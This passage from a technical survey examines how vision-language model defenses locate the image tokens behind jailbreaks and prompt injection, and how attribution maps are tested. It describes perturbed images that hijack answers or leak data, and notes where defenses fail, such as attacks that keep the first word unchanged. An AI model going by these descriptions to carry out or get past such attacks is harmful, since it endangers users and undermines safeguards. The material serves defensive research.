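The maps are only individual examples, though. They also show weak attention to harmless objects such as a chair, so the model may be attending weakly to the whole picture, not just to the dangerous parts.

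The broader evidence is indirect. The team paired the question "How can I make the item in the image?" with 100 pictures of harmless objects and 100 of dangerous ones, such as firearms and explosives. They used the Fisher discriminant ratio to measure how well the hidden state of the last token separated the two groups. For a single variable, this ratio is the squared difference between the two group means divided by the sum of the groups' variances. The ratio was low across the layers, and adding a safety prompt didn't raise it. A one-sentence description of the picture raised both the ratio and the attention to the object.

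The description also states the danger in words, so some of the improvement may come from the text alone. Removing the picture but keeping the description lowered the ratio, so the picture still contributed something. To show that weak attention causes the unsafe answers, an experiment would have to strengthen attention to the bomb's tokens without adding words.

Risk-adaptive Activation Steering (RAS), the safeguard that came out of this work, adds the description and a safety prompt to the question, measures how closely the start of the model's reply resembles a refusal, and pushes the model toward refusing in proportion to that resemblance. In the extended version, this lowered LLaVA-1.5's attack success rate on FigStep from 59.3% to 2.8%. The result supports the use of descriptions, but it isn't evidence that attention can locate a risk, because RAS doesn't use attention to flag tokens.

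### When strong attention misleads

A token can also receive strong attention and contribute almost nothing, as attention sinks do. Kang and colleagues explain this by looking at what attention carries. When text token $i$ attends to visual token $j$, it receives the vector

$$\alpha_{ij}\, x_j W$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, $x_j$ is the visual token's hidden state and $W$ is a matrix that belongs to the head. In visual sinks, the weight is large but the whole vector is short. The length of this vector is therefore a better score than the weight alone, though it still doesn't show whether the information changes the answer.

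The choice of heads also matters, because ranking them by strength alone could select those that attend mostly to sinks. Kang and colleagues discard heads that give less than 20% of their attention to the picture, then keep those that direct most of their visual attention to non-sink tokens. In their examples, these heads focus on the object in question, while the others produce vague or scattered maps.

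An attention map can also miss indirect influence if it is read only from the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first word of its answer. When Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues blocked that token from attending to any part of the picture, in all layers at once, the models kept at least 92% of the difference between their verdicts on safe and unsafe pictures. When the researchers instead blocked the text after the picture from attending to it, only 24 to 56% of the difference remained. The evidence had reached the last token through the words of the question. Taking the maximum over all text tokens, as Park and Choi do, avoids this mistake.

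Even a good map of token influence may not show whether an answer is correct. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the best combination of attention features explained at most 8% of the variation in answer reliability. The models needed attention to answer, but where they attended barely predicted whether they would be right.

### A few tokens that carry an attack

*Localize and Neutralize* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents Gradient Token Masking (GTM), which uses gradients to defend against adversarial perturbations. GTM targets prompt injection, in which an input makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. For example, a perturbed photograph might make the model recommend a malicious website no matter what the user asks.

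Before building the safeguard, the team tested whether such an attack depends on the whole image. They took a perturbed image that made Qwen2-VL output a fixed string, replaced a window of consecutive visual tokens with zeros, and measured the attack success rate, repeating the test as they moved the window along the sequence. The attack worked as well as before at most window positions, but its success rate fell sharply at a few narrow intervals.

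The perturbation could change every pixel, so the concentrated effect reflects something about the model and not just where the attacker made changes. A jailbreak picture gave a similar pattern, as did a picture with the perturbation confined to a patch 100 pixels wide, although a concentrated effect is less surprising in that case.

The test controls for the number of tokens removed, which the main experiments on RAI and SafePTR do not. Every window removes the same number, so the sharp falls must depend on which tokens it covers. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the few critical tokens could sustain the attack by themselves, but the test does not establish this, because that would require removing all the other tokens. The windows also follow the reading order, so each covers a horizontal strip, and two distant groups of tokens that could replace each other would both appear unimportant.

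### When the attacker keeps the first word

The sliding window is impractical as a localizer because it needs a separate run of the model for every position and a way to tell whether the attack succeeded. A gradient needs only one forward and one backward pass. If $e_j$ is a visual token, $x$ the user's text, $y$ the picture and $t_{1:l}$ the attacker's target response, the most direct score is

$$\left\lVert \nabla_{e_j} \log P(t_{1:l} \mid x, y) \right\rVert$$

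which measures how sensitive the probability of the whole target is to that token. This is slow to compute for a long response, and a safeguard doesn't know the attacker's target in advance. A cheaper score uses only the first word that the model is about to produce (strictly, the first text token).

The score that takes less compute can miss an attack that leaves the first word of the response unchanged. Suppose a user asks about a photograph, and the model would normally answer "The picture shows a bridge". An attacker who wants the response "The user's password is" doesn't need to change the first word. The gradient then shows which tokens support "The", and these may have little to do with the attack.

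Zhang and colleagues express this as a theorem. If $\tau$ is the first word in both cases, then

$$\nabla_{e_j} \log \pi(\tau \mid x, y_{\text{adv}}) = \nabla_{e_j} \log \pi(\tau \mid x, y_{\text{clean}}) + O(\epsilon)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's probability for the next word, and $O(\epsilon)$ is a remainder that shrinks at least in proportion to $\epsilon$, the size of the change in the visual tokens. The proof assumes that the model gives the word $\tau$ a probability near 1 on the clean picture, that the attacker keeps this word, that the visual tokens change only slightly, and that the gradient varies smoothly.

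Near-certainty by itself shrinks every token's score toward zero. In a choice between two words, the gradient of $\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the chosen word, is proportional to $1-p$. This factor is 0.4 when $p$ is 60% but only 0.001 when $p$ is 99.9%. The shrinkage also weakens the team's interpretation of the theorem. They conclude that the clean part of the gradient hides the attack, but if the clean part is close to zero, the remainder need not be smaller than it.

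### The score in GTM and its theorem

GTM replaces the first word's probability with the length of a hidden state. If $h_1$ is the last-layer hidden state from which the model predicts the first word, the score of token $j$ is

$$s_j = \Big\lVert \nabla_{e_j} \lVert h_1 \rVert_2 \Big\rVert_2$$

The inner part is the length of $h_1$, and the score measures how quickly that length changes as the token changes. GTM sets the 5% of visual tokens with the highest scores to zero before the model answers.

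The score measures changes in length but not in direction. For example, suppose $h_1$ is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, and each token is a single number. Raising token A by a small amount $\delta$ moves $h_1$ by $(\delta, 0)$, which changes its length by about $0.6\delta$, so token A scores 0.6. Raising token B by the same amount moves $h_1$ by $(4\delta, -3\delta)$. This movement is five times as large, but it is at right angles to $h_1$ and leaves the length almost unchanged, so token B scores 0.

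A second theorem is meant to justify the score. It states that $s_j$ ranks tokens in the same order as the gradient of the whole target response, apart from a small error. The proof adds three assumptions to the earlier four. The attack must succeed, and the model must behave almost linearly near the attacked picture, with the rest of the response depending on the picture mainly through $h_1$. The last assumption is

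$$g \approx \lambda h_1, \qquad \lambda > 0$$

where $g$ is the gradient, with respect to $h_1$, of the loss on the rest of the target. In other words, the later words must be sensitive to the length of $h_1$ and not to its direction. In the example, this assumption rules out any attack that works through token B.

This is a very strong condition for a vector of several thousand numbers, and it appears only in the appendix. Zhang and colleagues could test it by measuring the angle between $g$ and $h_1$, but they don't report doing so. The dependence on $h_1$ is also doubtful, because the later words draw on earlier layers and on the first word itself, and no later position takes the last layer's hidden state as input. The score could still work if the tokens that strongly affect $h_1$ also tend to affect the later words, but that would need to be tested.

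The experimental results are mixed. Both versions in the table mask the same share of tokens and differ only in the score. UltraBreak and JPS are published jailbreaks that steer the beginning of the response.

| Attack | Undefended ASR | ASR with first-word score | ASR with GTM's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word differs | not given | 0.91% | 0.91% |
| First word matches | not given | 30.91% | 24.55% |
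| UltraBreak | 71.54% | 13.08% | 7.88% |
| JPS | 97.69% | 31.54% | 20.19% |

The rates in the first two rows are multiples of 1/110, so the difference between 30.91% and 24.55% is probably seven attacks out of 110, which could easily be due to chance. The UltraBreak and JPS tests used all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set, and their results make it much more likely that GTM's score is really better.

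But the advantage is smaller than the theorem suggests. When the first word matches, the simple score still stops most UltraBreak and JPS attacks, although it should fail. A quarter of the attacks get past GTM in the same case, even though its score should recover the right ranking. Some of these attacks may succeed even if GTM masks the right tokens. Scoring the same attacks with the gradient of the full target would show how much of the failure comes from the ranking.

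### GTM's results and its cost

GTM works very well against most of the perturbations it was designed for. It lowered the average ASR of VMA, which attackers can use to leak private data or hijack the answer, among other goals, from 99.6% to 1.3% in LLaVA-1.5 and from 90.5% to 0% in Qwen2-VL. For jailbreak images with four sizes of perturbation, the ASR in Qwen2-VL fell from 68–97% to less than 1%. The average response time rose only from 3.28 to 3.50 seconds. None of these attackers had adapted their attack to GTM.

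The results are weaker when the attacker also changes the text, which GTM leaves alone. The attack success rate fell from 98.2% to 24.5% for one such attack, UMK, but only from 30.9% to 20.9% for another, BAP.

GTM also masks 5% of the tokens in harmless pictures. The main text describes virtually no loss on MM-Vet, but the appendix reports that Qwen2-VL's score fell from 62.3 to 56.8. Accuracy on HR-Bench-4K, which asks about tiny objects in very large pictures, fell from 67.6% to 61.8%. Zhang and colleagues point out that the similar size of the two drops suggests small objects are not especially vulnerable, but both drops are still nearly 9% of the original score.

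That is a large loss for so few tokens. Random replacement had little effect in tests by Schaumlöffel and colleagues, although they used a different model and task. The loss is probably larger here because GTM's score measures a token's influence, whether harmful or not, and in an ordinary photograph the most influential tokens are often those that support the correct answer.

### Comparing a good answer with a bad one

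GTM's score has no sign, so it can't distinguish a token that favors an unsafe answer from one that favors a refusal. GrAInS, a method from Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, addresses this by comparing two answers. If $y_{\text{pos}}$ is the preferred answer and $y_{\text{neg}}$ the dispreferred one, it applies integrated gradients to

$$f(x) = \log P(y_{\text{pos}} \mid x) - \log P(y_{\text{neg}} \mid x)$$

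and gives each token a single score. A positive score means that the token favors the preferred answer, and a negative score means that it favors the other. The input $x$ includes both text and visual tokens, so the method can also attribute an unsafe answer to the user's words.

The comparison cancels any influence that a token has on both answers. In the workbench case, the note probably makes any reply about guns more likely, including a refusal that mentions them, so the score would leave out part of its influence. The altered wall shifts the model from refusing to answering and should keep a strongly negative score. GrAInS might therefore rank the wall above the note, even though removing either one would prevent the unsafe answer.

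Nguyen and colleagues chose integrated gradients because an ordinary gradient can vanish when a model is confident. They checked the signs of the scores by removing tokens. Removing the most negative tokens increased the models' preference for the good answer, and removing the most positive ones reduced it. But this check used text-only models and questions about factual accuracy, so it doesn't show that the scores are right for visual tokens. In the experiments by Schaumlöffel and colleagues, integrated gradients recovered less than half of an object's effect on recognition.

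A safeguard would also need both answers before it could score a user's picture. GrAInS avoids this by computing the scores in advance, on examples that come with a good and a bad answer. For each example, it blanks out the tokens with the most positive scores and records how the last token's hidden state shifts in each layer, then does the same for the tokens with the most negative scores. From these shifts, it finds one typical direction for each group and subtracts the negative group's direction from the positive group's. While the model answers, GrAInS adds the result to the model's hidden states and rescales them to their original length.

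GrAInS doesn't flag any tokens in the user's picture. It raised the share of preferred answers on SPA-VL, a collection of safety-related questions about pictures, by 8.11 percentage points. This is weak evidence that its scores located the right tokens, because a typical direction taken from many examples can be useful even if GrAInS selected the wrong tokens in some of them.

### Removing tokens at random

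The most direct way to measure a token's influence is to remove it, but removing a single token often has almost no effect because neighboring tokens hold the same information. *Steering Away from Harm* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2024, later presented at CVPR) introduced ASTRA, which removes random sets of tokens instead.

It starts with 16 pictures that carry adversarial perturbations. For each picture, ASTRA draws 96 random masks. A mask $g$ has a 1 for every visual token it keeps and a 0 for every token it removes. ASTRA gives the model the masked picture with a harmful request and records $f(g)$, the log probability of a reply that begins with "Sure". It then fits a linear formula to the 96 results by choosing a constant $b$ and a weight $w_j$ for each token that minimize

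$$\sum_{i=1}^{96} \big(f(g_i) - b - w \cdot g_i\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

This method is called Lasso. Its second term penalizes nonzero weights, so most tokens get a weight of zero. Without the penalty, 96 results would be too few to determine 576 weights. Lasso works well if only a few tokens matter, as the sliding-window test suggests for perturbations. ASTRA keeps the 15 tokens with the highest weights, or 2.6% of the picture in LLaVA-1.5.

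Random masks can reveal tokens that duplicate each other. Suppose an attack works whenever at least one of two tokens is present, and $f$ is 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. Removing either token alone changes nothing. But over all four combinations, $f$ averages 1 when the first token is present and 0.5 when it is absent. The same is true of the second token, so a linear fit without the penalty gives each a weight of 0.5.

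However, the weights don't show whether an attack needs both tokens or works with either one. If it needs both, $f$ averages 0.5 when the first token is present and 0 when it is absent, so both weights are again 0.5. Masking one token would stop this attack but not the previous one.

If each token has an even chance of removal, the masks also hide about half of the picture in each run, and a token's influence may be different when the rest of the picture is intact. The score also depends on the word "Sure". Like a score based on the first word, it could miss the important tokens when an attack leads to a reply that begins differently.

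ASTRA, too, uses the flagged tokens only before the model answers. It measures how masking them changes the model's hidden state and averages this change over the 16 pictures to get a direction associated with jailbreaks. As the model answers, ASTRA reduces the part of the hidden state that points in this direction. The preparation takes 4,608 masked runs, with three harmful requests for each of the 16 pictures, but ASTRA then adds almost no delay to answers.

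Wang and colleagues tested whether it matters which tokens are selected. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) for Qwen2-VL under perturbations of increasing size, measured in color steps out of 255.

| Source of the direction | 16 steps | 32 steps | 64 steps | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 67.3% | 70.5% | 71.8% | 76.4% |
| Random direction | 64.6% | 67.3% | 69.1% | 76.4% |
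| Whole picture | 46.8% | 47.3% | 42.7% | 22.7% |
| 15 highest-weighted tokens | 6.1% | 5.0% | 18.2% | 15.5% |

The direction built from the 15 selected tokens worked much better than the one built from the whole picture, except when the perturbation had no size limit. In that case the attack can overwrite the original photograph, so the whole-picture direction contains less ordinary content. The table has no direction built from 15 random tokens, so the comparison doesn't show that the selected tokens work better than a random subset would.

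### A trigger is not the same as harmful content

GTM and ASTRA look for the tokens that trigger an attack, while RAI and the system by Hang and colleagues look for harmful content. An attacker optimizes a trigger for a particular model and can place it in a harmless image, such as a picture of a blank wall or a landscape painting. A localizer that searched such an image for weapons would correctly find none, but it would miss the trigger.

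A FigStep picture contains a harmful instruction as text, and the model reads it as it would a picture of a shopping list. The text strongly influences the answer in both cases, so influence alone can't show which picture is dangerous. A signed score could help, but only if the two answers it compares reflect the difference between a harmful request and a harmless one.

Triggers also seem to depend on fewer tokens. In GTM's sliding-window test, losing one narrow interval was enough to disrupt an attack, whereas most FigStep attacks survived when SafePTR removed 2.5% of the tokens. The comparison is rough because SafePTR chose its tokens differently and removed them only in certain layers.

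The right response to a flagged token also depends on whether it is a trigger or harmful content. Masking a trigger does little harm if the localizer is accurate, because the trigger contains nothing the user needs, but masking harmful content can hide a hazard that the model should warn about.

Success on one task therefore doesn't guarantee success on the other. *Localize and Neutralize* tests GTM only on attacks that use a perturbed picture, so its results don't show how GTM would handle FigStep or an ordinary photograph of a weapon. Wang and colleagues derived ASTRA's direction from perturbed pictures but also tested it on other attacks. In Qwen2-VL, it lowered the ASR from 74.6% to 21.8% for new perturbations, but only from 38.8% to 33.8% for harmful phrases written in a picture.

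*Attention Misses Visual Risk* reports a similar contrast in its tests of ASTRA on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. ASTRA lowered the ASR of perturbation attacks from 43.1% to 17.4%, but on SPA-VL, where the pictures have no perturbation, the ASR fell only from 47.2% to 41.5%. FigStep's pictures have no perturbation either, yet its ASR fell from 59.3% to 14.2%. The direction must therefore affect more than the perturbations it came from, but the results don't show which other harmful content it will cover.

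## How attribution maps are tested against what the model does

GTM, GrAInS and ASTRA all rank visual tokens by their influence before they defend a model, but a defense can work even when its ranking is wrong, so the ranking has to be tested separately. Researchers usually remove or restore tokens in the order of their scores and record how the output changes. They have also tested rankings by scrambling the model's weights, making realistic edits to images, and placing a target at a known position.

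### Removing and restoring tokens in order

In the deletion test, a researcher removes the token with the highest score, then the next highest, and continues until the picture is blank. After each step, the researcher records the probability that the model gives to its original answer. With a faithful map, this probability should fall quickly. The insertion test starts from a blank picture and restores the tokens in the same order, so the probability should rise quickly. Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, write the two scores as areas under the resulting curves:

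$$\text{Del} = \int_0^1 f(I \setminus I_k,\, T)\,dk \qquad \text{Ins} = \int_0^1 f(I_\emptyset \cup I_k,\, T)\,dk$$

Here $I$ is the picture, $T$ is the text, $I_k$ is the highest-scoring share $k$ of the patches, $I_\emptyset$ is a blank picture, and $f$ is the model's confidence in the answer. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

Suppose a picture has five tokens, and a map ranks them A, B, C, D, E. The model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 with the full picture and 0.1 with a blank one.

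| Number of tokens removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability during deletion | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability during insertion | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The area equals the average of each pair of neighboring values, summed and multiplied by the step width, 0.2. The deletion score is (0.70 + 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.10) × 0.2 = 0.28, and the insertion score is (0.25 + 0.60 + 0.85 + 0.90 + 0.90) × 0.2 = 0.70.

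If a map ranked the tokens in the opposite order, the deletion test would remove E first and A last. The picture would pass through the same states as in the insertion test above, but in reverse, so the deletion score would be 0.70 and the insertion score 0.28. Random rankings therefore get the same average score on both tests, provided that both blank out tokens in the same way. This makes the difference between the two scores easier to interpret than either score alone. Insertion minus deletion is 0.42 for the good map and averages 0 for random rankings.

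### Pictures with holes

The main flaw of both tests, which Sundararajan and colleagues raised in 2017, is that the probability of the answer may fall merely because a picture with blank patches is unlike anything in the model's training data. This could also distort comparisons between maps. A map that scatters its top tokens across the picture may break up more outlines than one that clusters them, and so get a better deletion score without being more faithful.

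In 2018, Hooker and colleagues proposed a test of attribution methods for image classifiers called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They removed the pixels that an attribution method scored highest from both the training and test pictures, trained a new model on the altered training pictures, and measured its accuracy. They retrained so that the model would be tested on the same kind of altered pictures it had learned from. Several popular attribution methods did no better on this test than a random choice of pixels.

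But the retrained model may learn to use evidence that the original ignored. If the workbench photograph had two copies of the note and the original model used only one, a retrained model could learn to use the other. ROAR would then show little loss of accuracy, even though the map had correctly identified the note that the original model used. Retraining a VLM for every map would also take an enormous amount of compute.

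An easier precaution is to replace tokens with something less disruptive than a blank, such as the average tokens that Schaumlöffel and colleagues used in their object ablations. Removing the same number of random tokens also helps, because it shows how much damage comes from missing tokens in general.

### When the text is enough

VLMs add another complication, because a model can often guess the answer from the question. Ky and colleagues give the example "Is there a tennis racket?" They used a hand-drawn box around the relevant object as a stand-in for a perfect map. When the model could guess the answer, the deletion curve stayed nearly flat, so the box got a poor score.

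A flat curve in the deletion test has two possible explanations, and the test can't distinguish between them. The model may use both the picture and the text, with either one being enough, or it may ignore the picture. If it ignores the picture, the box around the racket is plausible but unfaithful, and the poor score is correct.

Ky and colleagues compared attribution methods on versions of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL-3.5 with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They ranked the methods by insertion minus deletion, once by changing only the picture and once by changing only the text. The two rankings were essentially unrelated, with a Kendall's rank correlation of −0.06 (1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones). They conclude that the usual tests are unreliable, but the rankings could also differ because some methods are good at ranking image patches and bad at ranking words.

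Their alternative measures synergy, meaning how much the answer depends on the picture and the text together. In the deletion half of the measure, they remove the top-ranked tokens from the picture, from the text and from both, and calculate

$$\text{syn} = f_{\text{both removed}} - f_{\text{picture removed}} - f_{\text{text removed}} + f_{\text{nothing removed}}$$

Suppose the model needs both pieces of evidence, and its confidence drops from 1 to 0 when either is missing. A map that highlights both pieces then scores 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. If either piece is enough on its own, the same map scores 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1. A map that highlights nothing important scores 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. So in the redundant cases that motivated the new measure, a map that correctly highlights both pieces scores lower than one that highlights nothing important.

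The measure makes more sense when the answer needs both the picture and the text. Ky and colleagues chose their three datasets to discourage guessing from the text. Unlike a text jailbreak with a blank picture, a FigStep attack would also meet this condition, because neither its standard sentence nor its picture is enough by itself to produce the unsafe answer.

The differences between methods were small. AttnLRP, which traces relevance backwards through the model's attention layers, had the best average score, 0.102, compared with 0.073 for random maps. Scores varied much more between questions, with a standard deviation of 0.13 for AttnLRP. Its advantage over random maps is statistically significant, but it is weak evidence that AttnLRP is right about any one picture.

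### How far apart the methods are

Yuan and colleagues ran the largest recent comparison of insertion and deletion scores on models that reason before answering. They tested eight attribution methods, including their own, VTRACE, on six visual reasoning benchmarks that cover material such as mathematical diagrams and puzzles. VTRACE addresses two problems with earlier methods.

One problem is that a patch can influence the answer through many intermediate words. Let $W_{ij}$ be the direct contribution of token $i$ to a later token $j$, scaled so that the largest is about 1. The entries of $W^2$ then add up all routes that pass through one other token, those of $W^3$ all routes through two, and so on. VTRACE adds up every route:

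$$R = \gamma W + \gamma^2 W^2 + \gamma^3 W^3 + \dots = (\mathbf{I} - \gamma W)^{-1} - \mathbf{I}$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the weight given to longer routes, and $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix. Suppose a patch contributes 0.1 directly to the answer and 0.5 to each of four reasoning words, each of which contributes 0.5 to the answer. With $\gamma = 1$, the direct route adds 0.1 and the four indirect routes add 4 × 0.25 = 1. The officer's cap could rise from 164th of 176 patches to 2nd in this way because its influence passed through words such as "wearing" and "badge", and no single route accounted for most of it. This one example doesn't show how often direct attribution misses a decisive patch by so much.

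Text also tends to outrank visual evidence when a method scores both together. In one example, the model correctly counted two dogs, but the ten highest-ranked tokens from two earlier methods, IFR and FlashTrace, included no image patches. Option letters, punctuation and words from the question took up much of the ranking. VTRACE corrects for this by masking all the visual tokens, all the text tokens and then both, and rescaling the visual scores to match the image's share of the effect. This brought seven patches into the top ten in the dog example. Without such a correction, a safeguard that used one threshold for words and patches could easily miss the relevant image patches. SafePTR avoids the problem by ranking the two groups separately.

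The main tests used the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. For each question, Yuan and colleagues kept the model's written reasoning and answer fixed and measured how the likelihood of the whole response changed as they removed or restored tokens. The table shows averages over the six benchmarks for tests that removed or restored only visual tokens.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Difference |
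|---|---|---|---|
| ReAGent | 0.509 | 0.454 | 0.055 |
| HETA | 0.524 | 0.449 | 0.075 |
| FlowTracer | 0.563 | 0.397 | 0.166 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.584 | 0.414 | 0.170 |
| IFR | 0.577 | 0.389 | 0.188 |
| FlashTrace | 0.585 | 0.382 | 0.203 |
| AttnLRP | 0.585 | 0.376 | 0.209 |
| VTRACE | 0.636 | 0.338 | 0.298 |

VTRACE had the best scores on every benchmark. On average, its insertion score was 6.8% higher and its deletion score 9.3% lower than those of the strongest rival on each benchmark, or about 0.04 on both scales. When text tokens were changed as well, the advantages were 7.1% and 18.0%. The gaps among AttnLRP, FlashTrace and IFR are small enough that another set of questions might reorder them. ReAGent and HETA are not far above the zero difference expected from guessing.

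Most of VTRACE's advantage on visual tokens comes from counting indirect routes. In a separate comparison, its insertion score fell from 0.631 to 0.578 when it did not count them, which is about the same as the scores of the best competing methods.

The scoring method may understate how much the model needed the picture to write its response, because at every step the model is still given the earlier words of that response. If the reasoning already states that the man is wearing a police badge, the next words may remain likely even after the badge is removed from the picture. The test therefore measures how well the picture supports an existing response. VTRACE also needs the finished response, so a safeguard could use it to check a draft, but not to flag tokens before the model starts writing.

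*Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents EAGLE, a method that divides the picture into regions and ranks them one at a time. At each step, it adds the region that most increases the sum of two quantities: the probability of the response when only the chosen regions are visible, and the drop in probability when they are missing. The insertion and deletion tests measure almost exactly these quantities, so EAGLE's good scores are weak evidence that it is more faithful in any broader sense. The scores are still a useful benchmark for other methods because they give an idea of how high scores on these tests can go.

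| Method, on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 | Captions: insertion | Captions: deletion | Questions: insertion | Questions: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.530 | 0.532 | 0.776 | 0.775 |
| iGOS++ | 0.529 | 0.517 | 0.772 | 0.770 |
| EAGLE | 0.597 | 0.455 | 0.796 | 0.747 |

The captions describe COCO photographs, and the questions come from MMVP, a test of visual perception. LLaVA-CAM, which was developed for VLMs, did about as well as a random ranking on both. On the questions, even EAGLE's difference was only 0.05, so they could barely separate good maps from bad ones. EAGLE's search is also slow. It needs $N(N+1)/2$ runs of the model for $N$ regions, or 1,830 for 60 regions, and took an average of 258 seconds per caption, compared with 15 for LLaVA-CAM.

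### Scrambling the model

Another kind of test changes the model instead of the picture. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using any model, produces images very similar to some attribution maps. A map could therefore look convincing without depending on the model it is meant to explain.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested whether attribution maps depend on what an image classifier has learned. The parameter test replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the new maps with the original ones. The data test shuffles the labels of the training pictures and trains a new model until it has memorized more than 95% of those labels. This model has learned nothing about what a bird or a digit looks like, so its maps should differ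 from those of a properly trained model.

Ordinary gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random.

Integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers were given random weights, and the magnitudes of the scores remained correlated with the original ones. But when the signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately. Adebayo and colleagues explain that the method multiplies gradients by the input, whose structure can dominate the result. Localizers that rank tokens by the magnitude of their integrated gradients, like the one Schaumlöffel and colleagues used, discard the signs, which depended most on the model in these tests. It is still unknown whether the same happens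 with visual tokens in a VLM.

Later work has questioned these checks, because a failure is not always the fault of the attribution method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the pictures used. Its tests combined several objects in a picture and made the correct label depend on only one of them, so a good map had to highlight that object. Guided backpropagation passed these tests. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that maps can remain deceptively similar after randomization because some of the input's structure survives it.

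The result of such a comparison also depends on how similarity is measured. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a paper on medical image classifiers, compared maps from a trained model with maps from a fully randomized one. For the maps built into its model, the overlap between the top 10% of patches was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Their cosine similarity was 0.963, which alone would suggest that almost nothing had changed. It was high because the maps were smooth and positive everywhere, even though they ranked the patches differently. A safeguard acts only on the top-ranked tokens, so the overlap is the relevant figure.

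*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that passing the test is only a minimum requirement. A localizer that assigned a random score to every token would pass, because its map would change every time.

### X-rays with a confirmed region

The deletion test shows what happens without certain tokens, but it doesn't provide a correct answer to compare a map with. In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) created one by combining expert markings with realistic edits.

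One study started from three collections of chest X-rays in which experts had drawn boxes around medical findings, and turned each finding into a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is evidence of an enlarged heart. A case qualified only if the model answered correctly, changed its answer when an image editor removed the finding from the marked region, and kept its answer when the editor altered everything outside that region. The edits fill the region with plausible tissue, so they largely avoid the problem of leaving holes in the image.

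This left 3,940 cases for six open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, 1,880 with a direct answer and 2,060 with written reasoning. The filter is very strict, and only 2.3% of the direct-answer cases passed it for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. The correct region is much better established in these cases than in most tests, but they may be unusually easy cases with the evidence concentrated in one place.

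Xiong and colleagues compared 11 existing methods based on attention, gradients, prompting the model for a box, or occlusion, which covers parts of the picture one at a time and measures the change in the output. They turned each map into a box by keeping everything above a threshold. They then measured overlap as the area this box shared with the expert's box, divided by the total area the two covered. The table shows the average overlap for direct answers, with one threshold for all models and with thresholds tuned to each method and model.

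| Method | Overlap, fixed threshold | Overlap, tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head | 14.0% | 25.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 13.2% | 26.4% |
| Occlusion | 20.4% | 25.8% |

Tuning nearly doubled two of the three figures, so a method's result depends heavily on a choice unrelated to how it scores tokens. Even the tuned maps scored poorly. In a separate experiment, boxes so broad that they contained 99.8% of the marked area had an overlap of 27.7%, slightly higher than that of the tuned maps.

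If a model relies on only one edge of a heart, a map that highlights just that edge would be faithful but would overlap little with the expert's box around the whole heart. Precision, the share of the highlighted area that lies inside the expert's box, is fairer to such a map. With the fixed threshold, integrated gradients had a precision of 46%, 15% and 34% on the three collections, compared with 39%, 8% and 23% for boxes that covered almost the whole image. Integrated gradients were therefore 1.2 to 2 times as precise as those boxes, but more than half of the area they highlighted was still outside the expert's box.

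The team's own method, MedFocus, had an average overlap of 37.9%. It outlines 11 parts of the chest, such as the left lung and the heart, blacks out each one (and some combinations), and picks whichever lowers the probability of the original response most. This direct intervention test can use a short list of candidates because all chests have the same parts, but a safeguard for arbitrary photographs has no such list.

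MedFocus may also have had an advantage on the ImaGenome collection because it takes its list of body parts from there. Its overlap was 54.3% on ImaGenome but only 14.9% on VinDr-CXR, where occlusion reached 13.6%. To check that the choice of region mattered, Xiong and colleagues blacked out the region MedFocus selected, which lowered the probability of the answer far more than blacking out a region of the same size elsewhere.

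### One black patch in a white grid

A similarity map, like those used in RAI and SafePTR, can fail on much simpler pictures than an X-ray. In *Needle in a Patched Haystack*, Zimmermann and Boussard (2025) generated grids with one special patch and moved it through every position. In the easiest set, the special patch was black and the others were white. In harder sets, the special patch contained a word, and the others were blank or contained a different word or filler text. The grids lined up exactly with each model's patches, so each grid had one clearly correct patch.

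They tested three models, scoring each patch by its cosine similarity to the words of a query. The models were ColPali and ColQwen, which are VLMs adapted for searching documents, and the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. On the black-and-white grids, ColPali never gave the black patch the highest score. The black patch still ranked near the top in most positions, but in some it ranked almost last. Many of the failures formed a ring near the bottom left of the picture, where ColPali's image encoder produces unusual vectors. ColQwen located the patch reliably in some positions and never in others.

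A localizer that flags the top 10% of tokens could still work despite a near miss, so ColPali's 0% overstates the problem for a safeguard. The dependence on position is more worrying, because if a token's similarity to "weapons" depends partly on its position in the image, a safeguard could flag a pistol on one side of the workbench and miss the same pistol on the other.

The models generally did better on text-heavy pages, which resemble the documents that ColPali and ColQwen were trained to search. Poor results on artificial grids may therefore not apply to photographs. The benchmark also tests only whether a map highlights a known patch. Zimmermann and Boussard point out that cosine similarity is not directly linked to the model's decision, so even a map that highlighted the correct patch every time could misrepresent that patch's influence on the answer.

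### What integrated gradients cannot guarantee

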